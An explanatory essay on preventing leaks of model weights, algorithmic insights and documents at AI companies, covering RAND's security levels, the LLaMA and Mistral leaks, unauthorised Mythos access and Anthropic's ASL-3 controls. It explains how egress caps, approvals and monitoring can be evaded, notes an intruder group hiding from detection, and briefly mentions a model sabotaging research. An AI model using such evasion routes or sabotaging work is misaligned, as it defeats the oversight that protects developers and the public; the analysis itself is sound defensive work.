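# Leak prevention in AI companies and the limits of access controls against insiders

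## What AI companies keep secret and what access controls do

AI companies hold information that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want, and leak prevention is the work of keeping that information from getting out without permission. Much of this work is access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who may reach a file, system or room. Leaks can involve insiders as well as outsiders. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a company's premises, systems or information, including contractors. At a large AI company, hundreds or thousands of insiders need some of the secret material to do their jobs.

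### Weights, insights and documents

Model weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, stored in one or more very large files. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model where its developer cannot monitor it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that the developer's safeguards on openly released models "can be bypassed". The safeguards on a stolen copy can be bypassed too.

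*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explained that stealing a model's weights is attractive because the thief can run the model without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Those models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs is why the weights matter so much. The defender's one physical advantage is that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and moving that much data takes time and shows up on a network.

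An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper, whether it is in code, in a document or in someone's head. RAND left these insights out of its 2024 study, partly because a model's architecture (its structure before training) is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and because many more people need to know it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied them for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They describe some insights that fit into a few spoken sentences and others that need tens of thousands of lines of code, and they find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat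 at a party.

Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately. A stolen training method takes time to produce results and is worth little to someone without computing power, data and good engineers, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it trains from then on.

The rest is plans, source code and internal documents, including launch dates, negotiating positions, test results and the programs that run the training. They range from one line to millions of lines, and copies collect on laptops, in shared folders and in chat channels. An insider can leak a launch date in a text message or take a whole code repository by downloading it. Access to this material is often broad. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that anyone there with access to the code could see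 technical details of many projects. But OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders.

### Four insiders

The thief copies material on purpose, for money, a new venture or a foreign government. He has reason to hide what he does and may know which of his actions the company monitors.

Careless employees can leak information without meaning any harm, by sending a file to the wrong address, publishing a folder by mistake, or saying too much after a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such mistakes among the major risks that technical controls alone cannot deal with. Warnings and automatic blocks do help with some of them, because these employees are not trying to evade the controls.

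Most employees who leave for a rival presumably take only their experience, but that experience includes the company's algorithmic insights. The company can close an employee's account and collect the laptop on the last day, but the employee will still know which experiments failed.

Finally, an employee may give material to a journalist, a regulator or the public because she thinks they ought to have it. One short document may be enough for her purpose. She may also be willing to be named, in which case the risk of being caught does little to deter her.

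One person can fit more than one of these descriptions, and a court may take years to decide which one fits. The distinctions are still useful because the same control works very differently on each kind of person.

### One request to use a model

The example below follows an engineer who wants to run an unreleased model on a set of test questions. It combines common practices, and real companies arrange the steps differently.

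The engineer first authenticates, which means proving she is who she claims to be. A password is weak proof. A physical security key is much stronger, and it stops a stranger who has bought or guessed her password. Authentication does nothing to stop the engineer herself, and little to stop an intruder who takes over her laptop after she has logged in.

Authorisation is a separate check on what this person may do. Software compares her role with a list of permissions, and it refuses a colleague in the sales team. RAND's list of security controls combines such role-based restrictions with encryption of the weights, which makes a copied file useless without the key. Authorisation can't stop anyone who is meant to have access. It also fails when somebody sets the permissions wrongly, or when a second copy of the file is stored in a less protected place. RAND includes both of these failures in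 its catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access that their present work requires. An engineer who needs only the model's answers can get them through an interface that never gives her the file of weights. RAND sees this as a large advantage of weights over other secrets, because most people who use them don't need to read them freely. Some experts RAND interviewed said that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

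Least privilege doesn't protect a file from people who need it for their work. It also weakens over time, because employees who change teams keep their old permissions unless someone removes them. Software can undermine it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show users material they don't have permission to open. Compartmentalisation applies a similar principle to knowledge by dividing information so that few people know all of it, but this limits how much colleagues can help each other.

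The engineer may have a good reason to move the weights themselves to another group of machines. Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve sensitive actions like this, so a thief working alone would have to recruit an accomplice or deceive the approver. Deceiving the approver is probably easier, since someone who sees dozens of routine requests a week gets used to approving them. The rule also covers only the actions that someone thought to include.

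Meanwhile, the systems should log who did what and when. Logs don't block theft, but they can shorten the time to detection, which is the time between the first unauthorised taking and its discovery, and they can deter employees who know about them. Both benefits depend on a person or program reading the logs, and on theft looking different from work. An engineer who opens two hundred design documents in a month may be stealing them, or she may have joined a new project.

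An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. The time needed to remove a file is its size divided by the permitted rate, *t = S / r*. As an illustration, two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, they would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and still 500 days if compressed to a quarter of their size. A research memo of 50 kilobytes would take about four seconds at the same average rate, so a cap that makes stealing the weights impractical does little to stop someone from stealing an idea. A busy model's legitimate output also uses up the allowance, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are a very useful tool for protecting weights or an ineffective one that would badly harm normal use.

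The last control is data-loss prevention, software that monitors for protected information leaving company systems and blocks or reports it. It can catch a marked document being sent to a private email account or a folder being copied to a USB stick, so it works well against carelessness. It is much worse at recognising paraphrased text, and it cannot detect an employee photographing the screen with a private phone.

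That photograph shows the basic limit of the whole sequence, which is that access controls determine who can reach information but not what an authorised person then remembers, photographs or repeats. A company can prevent photographs by banning phones from a room and, at the highest levels of protection, having someone supervise everyone who enters, but it can't stop people from remembering what they saw. Memory hardly matters for weights, since nobody memorises terabytes, but it is most of the problem for an insight that fits into three sentences.

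### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 study therefore sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed to stop attacks of the matching class. The staffing and budget figures are rough upper bounds for one operation.

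| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far less of everything | $1 million | Major infrastructure; for the insider, access | SL3 |
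| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

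RAND puts insiders in its third class of attacker, alongside criminal gangs, because both take a comparable investment to resist. SL3 is therefore the first security level meant to stop an insider. SL2 covers the fundamentals of good practice (encryption, security keys, logs, guarded data centres), and RAND notes that its threat model excludes insiders even though they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" against the misuse of its models. Under RAND's definition, that promise does not cover threats from employees.

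At SL3 a company adds controls on its own staff: far fewer people have access to the weights, interfaces make copying harder, several people must give approval, and a programme looks for insider threats. It also has two independent layers of security, so that one failure isn't enough to expose the weights. SL4 moves critical protections, including the limit on output, from software into hardware, adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and requires four layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers, a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and supervised access for everyone. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

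An insider who works for a state is harder to classify. Each of RAND's classes includes, by definition, everything that the classes below it can do, so an OC4 or OC5 operation may have an employee inside the company as well as a hundred or a thousand people outside it. RAND's catalogue includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. The agency can then combine the recruit's access with its own technical tools, money and patience. A system built to SL3 might well stop a disgruntled engineer acting alone but fail if a foreign intelligence service were supporting him.

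The scale rests on interviews with 32 experts and published evidence about past attacks, not on trials in which teams attacked real SL3 systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions are also imprecise. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that RAND attaches no probability to "likely". The SL5 definition is weaker still, requiring only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most attacks.

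### When a control holds, and what the record shows

Most secrets need to be kept only for their shelf life, which is how long they keep their value before others find them independently or something better replaces them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithmic insights have a shelf life of anywhere from weeks to years, while a launch date stops being worth protecting on the day of the launch. A control therefore works if it keeps a secret from anyone who could use it until its shelf life ends.

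By this test, a control has failed if the company catches a thief a year after he handed a training method to a capable rival, even though the company has enforced its rules. If a technique leaks after everyone has moved on to a better one, the control held, however embarrassing the leak. The words "anyone who could use it" need care, because a person with no data centre can do little with a stolen training recipe himself but can sell it to someone who has one.

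There is little public evidence of model weights being stolen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although there were reports of other security breaches. That finding seems to have held through most of 2026. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper from around the start of October 2026, said that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known, and named none. The word "few" may be loose wording, or it may include leaks like the one, arguably two, that RAND counted in 2024, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had just asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for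 data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

This offers little reassurance, because thefts can go undetected or unreported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. RAND reports that most of the long-running intrusions typical of states go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

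The lack of a public report is strong evidence against a theft only if the theft would probably have become public. Suppose that, before looking at the record, an observer puts the chance that someone has stolen a leading model's weights at *p*, and the chance that such a theft would be public by now at *q*. After finding no public report, the observer should lower the estimate to *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). With *p* at 30 per cent and *q* at 90 per cent, the estimate drops to about 4 per cent. With *q* at 20 per cent, it drops only to about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, but real thefts also differ in how likely they are to become public. Someone who steals weights to post them online makes the theft public, so the lack of reports is good evidence that this hasn't happened to today's closed models. A state that steals weights for its own use has every reason to keep the theft secret,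 so the lack of reports is only weak evidence against that kind of theft.

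## Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's early model: weights leaked by outside recipients

Restricted model weights from Meta leaked in March 2023, and weights from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in January 2024. In each case, the company had given the files to outsiders, one of whom apparently passed them on. Nobody seems to have broken in, which is probably why Bengio and colleagues did not count either leak as a confirmed theft.

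### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta offered the models under a noncommercial research licence (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). People in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants got a link and downloaded the weights to their own machines.

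The weights became public six or seven days later. A user named "llamanon" posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from each other's computers. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to Thursday evening, Indian time. The leak was easy to discover because somebody soon proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's own page on GitHub, a site where developers share code, saying this would save bandwidth.

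Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, said he started downloading the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. The pieces that had already arrived included the leaker's own download link from Meta, apparently by accident. He said the link still worked, at 220 megabytes a second, and that he was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. That is plausible because all four models total roughly 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which takes 18 minutes to download at that speed. The size of the weights didn't protect Meta here because Meta had deliberately set up a fast download.

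Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes putting a full copy on a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads. He assumes that thousands of people got the model this way.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its release strategy (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). This could describe an approved researcher who passed the files on or an applicant who lied to get them. Presser thought the leaker was an approved recipient, not a Meta employee.

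Meta also tried to get the copies removed. It sent GitHub a copyright notice dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak (Meta, 2023), and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories (project folders). But a torrent has no central host that can take the files down. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*, wrote that Meta eventually gave up. The licence still restrained people who cared about it. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that Stanford researchers who had built a variant of the model held back its weights while they talked to Meta, but that anyone with bad intentions could use the leaked copy.

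In a 6 June letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the protections around the release "seemingly minimal" (U.S. Senate, 2023). The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own systems instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

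Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta made the successor model, Llama 2, free for commercial use, as Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported. Meta no longer limited access to selected researchers. The main restriction on who could use the model, according to Fortune (2023), was that organisations with more than 700 million monthly users needed a licence from Meta. It is unclear whether the leak pushed Meta into this. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, declined to say what part the leak had played, and Meta had a record of open releases before LLaMA.

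LLaMA's weights stayed valuable for roughly 144 days, from the model's announcement until Meta released Llama 2, a better model, for free. The restriction on access to LLaMA's weights lasted about seven days.

### Mistral's early model, 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Someone posted the link on 4chan the same day. The upload specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people began to guess where it came from. The Decoder reported that the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests, and that only GPT-4 did better on one benchmark.

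Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking an old model, which Mistral had quickly retrained from Llama 2 to start work with a few selected customers. Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests loose terms, though he did not specify them.

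He also did not say when the customer received its copy, but he said that training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The copy therefore leaked at most about four months after the customer received it, and perhaps much sooner.

Mistral made no public attempt to get the files back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the page was still up when VentureBeat wrote about it. This response was sensible because the model was already old by Mistral's standards, a takedown would probably have worked no better than Meta's did, and the attention was good publicity.

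Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025, Mistral's business customers were paying for a platform that gave them access to both its open and closed models. A customer that uses a closed model through this platform doesn't receive the weights, so its employees have no file to leak.

### Why approving recipients was not enough

Meta's main control was deciding who could have the files, and this control stopped working once a recipient had downloaded them. The copy was then on a computer belonging to a university or another company, where Meta could not log who opened it, limit how fast it was transferred out or delete it when the project ended. Meta could only disable its own download link, and by then the torrent was already spreading.

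Each recipient also added another organisation's insiders to the people who could leak the weights. Meta may have vetted a professor carefully, but it had not vetted the students who shared her server or the staff who ran it, and it had no control over how well her university kept out intruders. Similarly, Mistral had chosen its customers but not their employees.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. After such a leak, access restrictions mostly keep out people who follow the rules. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably damage trust between companies and academics and make it harder for people to release things.

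### What marking a copy can do

A company can make each recipient's copy, or the link that delivers it, slightly different and record who got which. If one turns up in public, the company can look up who received it.

The LLaMA leak included a mark of this kind. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had left in a unique identifier meant to trace leakers. According to Presser, the identifier was the download link. He thought Meta had probably generated it for one person and could find that person by looking up the link in its records. The weights themselves seem to have had no individual mark. An engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked version with the official one for The Verge and found that they matched. A more careful leaker could therefore have removed the evidence by deleting one small file. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin, so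 it is unclear whether the company identified anyone.

Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model had a watermark, a mark hidden in the model. He also said whose employee had leaked it, but did not say that Mistral learned this from the watermark. If every customer's copy had the same watermark, it would show only that the model was Mistral's.

A watermark in the weights is harder to remove than a link, but it has to survive changes to the file. The leaked Mistral model was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely so it could run on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and about 35 gigabytes at four bits. Rounding on this scale could erase a mark hidden in the last digits, and further training could weaken it. Two recipients could also compare their copies to find where they differed.

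Even a perfect mark identifies only the account that received the copy. The leaker might be a colleague of the recipient or a hacker who broke into the recipient's computer. Attribution is still useful because the company learns which partner to stop supplying and whom it could sue.

Marks can also deter recipients from leaking, but only those who know about the marks and have something to lose. Neither leak is much evidence of how well this works, because recipients who were deterred didn't make the news. Marking cannot bring leaked files back. Even if Meta had identified the leaker on 3 March, the weights would still have been on other people's computers.

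### Hosted access and its costs

A company can instead keep the weights on servers it controls and let outsiders send requests to the model through an interface (API). The company can then see the requests, limit their number, update the safeguards and close accounts. In 2023, the senators wrote to Meta that companies could update and control centralised models more effectively in response to abuse.

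Hosted access limits what outside researchers can do. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish discuss the LLaMA and Mistral leaks and agree that API-only access effectively prevents leaks of weights. But they call it "too strong", because auditors who can see only a model's answers cannot reliably find its flaws, and studying its internal workings is almost impossible without deeper access.

Volkov and colleagues suggest two compromises. An auditor could work with the full model in a secure reading room, handing over phones and storage devices at the door, as people do in intelligence and nuclear work. Or she could view the model on a locked-down laptop with no USB port or printer connection, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Both would make getting data out much slower. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they leave the drawbacks for later work, including how much less an auditor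 would get done. Neither leak came from an audit, as they acknowledge, but any recipient of the weights poses the same problem.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Unauthorised people can still gain access to a hosted model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave 40-odd organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to help them improve their defences. According to Tech Brew (2026), members of a private group on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that they gained access to the model the same day.

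One member of the group that accessed Anthropic's model Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was located online. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

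When Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, the group still had access after two weeks of regular use. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, which suggests that it learned of the access from the journalists. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment.

Nothing in these accounts indicates that the group obtained the model's weights, which Anthropic protects separately, although headlines called the incident a leak of the model. The group was using a model that ran on someone else's computers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the members stuck to harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them and cut them off. People with a copy of the weights would have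 had no reason to be so careful, because they could have asked the model for anything and kept it for good.

Unauthorised use can still do serious harm. A hacker may need only one good answer, and closing the account afterwards doesn't undo that. A rival could also collect many answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Cutting users off therefore helps only if the company notices them quickly, which is hard when they behave like ordinary customers.

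David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen". He also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence for that guess about China, but he is right that giving more people access makes a leak more likely. A hosted model has fewer places from which the weights can leak, but every partner still adds employees, contractors and passwords through which someone can reach the model.

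An intruder who uses a partner's passwords looks like a legitimate user. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes an October 2026 case that involved customer data, not weights. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, found that someone had misused its internal credentials, and Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks. Uber said the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts.

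## Anthropic: tight limits on weights, accidental leaks of documents and code

A company that keeps a model on its own servers must still protect it from its staff and from anyone who takes over a staff member's account. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly described how it does this. In March 2026 it accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents and the source code of its coding assistant, none of which those measures covered.

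### The ASL-3 security measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards the company should have. Until 2026 it set out these safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". ASLs are a separate scale from RAND's security levels, which have similar names.

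Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed ASL-3. Filters on Anthropic's servers check questions and answers, but a stolen copy could be run without them, so the weights needed protection too.

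Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. Anthropic considered how attackers might get in through employees' devices, suppliers' software, offices and cloud services, then expand their limited access and get the data out. Security and related roles made up 5.2 per cent of its employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent that the policy had anticipated.

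Anthropic controls access to its weights through two-party authorisation. An employee who needs them has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic aims to prevent an attacker who takes over one account from getting the weights. Each approved request also gives the people watching for theft a reason and the approver's name to check.

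The second person is only useful if they sometimes refuse. Anthropic's report gives no figures for how many requests approvers handle or reject, so outsiders can't tell how much they check.

A thief could also steal the weights without requesting access to them, by changing a program that already has permission to read them. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, and digital signatures that show who made each change. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the reviews don't slow its engineers down much. Software on employees' computers blocks programs that Anthropic has not approved. Anthropic claims only that this stops less sophisticated malware.

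Anthropic planned some of these controls in October 2024, and its page of policy updates still lists those plans (Anthropic, 2026). The plans included fake model weights and other honeypots, which are decoys that set off an alarm when somebody touches them. Decoys partly solve the problem that theft looks like ordinary work, because nobody's job involves copying a fake model. Anthropic was using honeypots by May 2025, though its report doesn't specify what they contained.

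Beyond securing weights, Anthropic planned in 2024 to have several clearance levels and to restrict access to training techniques by role, which would protect some of its algorithmic insights. The ASL-3 report leaves the protection of these insights to the company's wider security programme and gives no details.

### How the egress limit works

Most of these measures are common at companies that take security seriously. Anthropic considers its limit on outgoing data less common. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, calls this control "preliminary". If an unusual amount of data starts to leave the secure computing environments where the weights are, security systems can block it.

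This control is meant for an attacker who has already got past the others. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough "over time" that even someone who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. In May 2025 it did not claim to have reached that point. It did report that setting a limit had an immediate benefit, because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

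Suppose that, under such a limit, 10 gigabytes a day can leave the system without anyone asking for an explanation. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a thief who stays within that allowance needs 100 days to remove it. If he first compresses the file tenfold, he needs 10 days. With a compression factor *c*, the earlier formula becomes *t = S / (c × r)*, where *r* is now the amount of unexplained data that can leave each day. Research in 2026 found that compression does shorten the time needed to remove a model's weights.

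Whether 100 days is long enough depends on how quickly the company detects the theft. If the security team takes 30 days to notice a steady trickle of data, it stops the first thief with 300 of his 1,000 gigabytes, which is not a working model. The second thief would have finished on day 10. To make him wait 100 days as well, the company would have to cut the allowance to one gigabyte a day.

A cut like that is difficult because small thefts are hard to detect among the company's normal traffic. If a service sends its customers two terabytes a day, 10 gigabytes is 0.5 per cent of that, and ordinary daily variation could be much larger. The company has to account for nearly all of its legitimate traffic before it can treat a small unexplained remainder as suspicious, so Anthropic's work on tracing its data flows is probably as important as the cap itself. The cap must also apply to the whole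 system. If the company permits 10 gigabytes a day through each of 20 exits, a thief using all of them could remove the uncompressed terabyte in five days.

The arithmetic assumes that the thief cannot change *r*. Some employees can, because somebody has to be able to raise the limit or exempt a transfer when the company moves its own models, for example to a new data centre. An administrator with that power, or someone who deceived the administrator, could make the theft look like an approved transfer. Extra review of changes to security infrastructure makes this harder, but only if exemptions go through the same review. In its 2025 report Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, so some exceptions or bypasses existed at the time.

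A network limit also doesn't affect someone who can copy the weights to a portable drive. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and carrying it out of the building creates no network traffic. A machine that refuses unknown devices, a guard or a locked server room might stop this person. Anthropic's report includes controls on devices and buildings, but in much less detail. The company also thinks it may eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, but someone could still carry the weights out on a drive.

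### Which insiders ASL-3 left out

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to withstand. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, as well as all insiders working for a state.

The new footnote defined these terms by access. Anthropic described a basic insider as someone without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider either "has persistent access" to such systems or "can request time-limited access". The definitions ignore skill, so a new researcher who knows nothing about security is a sophisticated insider if she can request access, while an expert hacker in the accounts department is a basic one. The mention of persistent access suggests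 that some people may still have had it, although the 2024 plans were to remove it.

| Attacker | Did ASL-3 have to stop them? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
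| Employees working for a foreign state | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new attack methods | No |

The excluded group therefore includes the engineer who needs permission to move weights between machines. Two-party authorisation still applies to her and may well stop her, but Anthropic did not have to show that it would. ASL-3 is narrower here than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop an insider who starts with access.

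Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. One danger ASL-3 addressed was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. The other ASL-3 danger was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. There Anthropic was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

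The first reason is weaker than it looks. One employee who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to everyone who downloaded them, which is roughly what happened with LLaMA. Having few possible thieves makes such a leak less likely but no less harmful. The company also couldn't fix a public copy of the weights the way it can fix a jailbreak within days or weeks. Anthropic could fairly answer that employees rarely do such things and that jailbreaks turn up all the time, but that argument depends on probability, which the changelog doesn't estimate.

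Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". The revision was short, but it meant the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. One could defend the change as honest, because the alternative was to activate a standard that the company might not have been able to meet. Anthropic also said it would keep working on defences against sophisticated insiders.

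### Did Anthropic meet the standard?

A critic outside the company went further in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum. The attackers that ASL-3 must stop include corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI. The critic argues that senior people at those companies could arrange physical access to the machines, and that a reasonably skilled team with unlimited access could extract the weights from today's data-centre hardware. If this is right, Anthropic was not protected against an attacker that its policy required it to stop.

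An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. The critic objected that "sophisticated insiders" would then include some 2,000 to 3,000 people, many of them at other companies, whereas most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. The employee then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He said that cloud staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were in scope after all. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners.

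The footnote's wording supports the critic's complaint about ambiguity. "Access to systems that process model weights" is broader than authorised access to the weights themselves, and could easily include a technician who services the servers. But the policy attaches the footnote to "internal employees", which suggests it was never meant to cover cloud staff. Anthropic also requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

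It is harder to judge whether the standard was met. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. The critic answered that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. Both points are reasonable, but neither comes from a test on the machines that run Claude. An independent test of those machines would be much better evidence than the footnote.

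### What version 3 and later reports changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. As part of its own plans, Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, although the details may change. It stopped listing required controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it thinks developers should make a strong argument that their protections are good enough for the danger.

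The industry recommendations are much more demanding about insiders. Once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not gain a significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive and security roughly at RAND's SL4 level. The policy therefore covers the people whom ASL-3 left out, but only in recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own.

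To improve detection at the same stage, the company itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This could leave people with less log reading, but it would not prevent a theft and would probably raise many false alarms. The logs would also put a great deal of sensitive information in one place.

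Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to the difficulty of reaching higher levels of security alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. These plans are public goals rather than firm commitments, and the company will grade itself against them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI said it was better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. That seems right, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to. GovAI also pointed out that whether the change does any good will depend on what Anthropic does with it and how other companies react.

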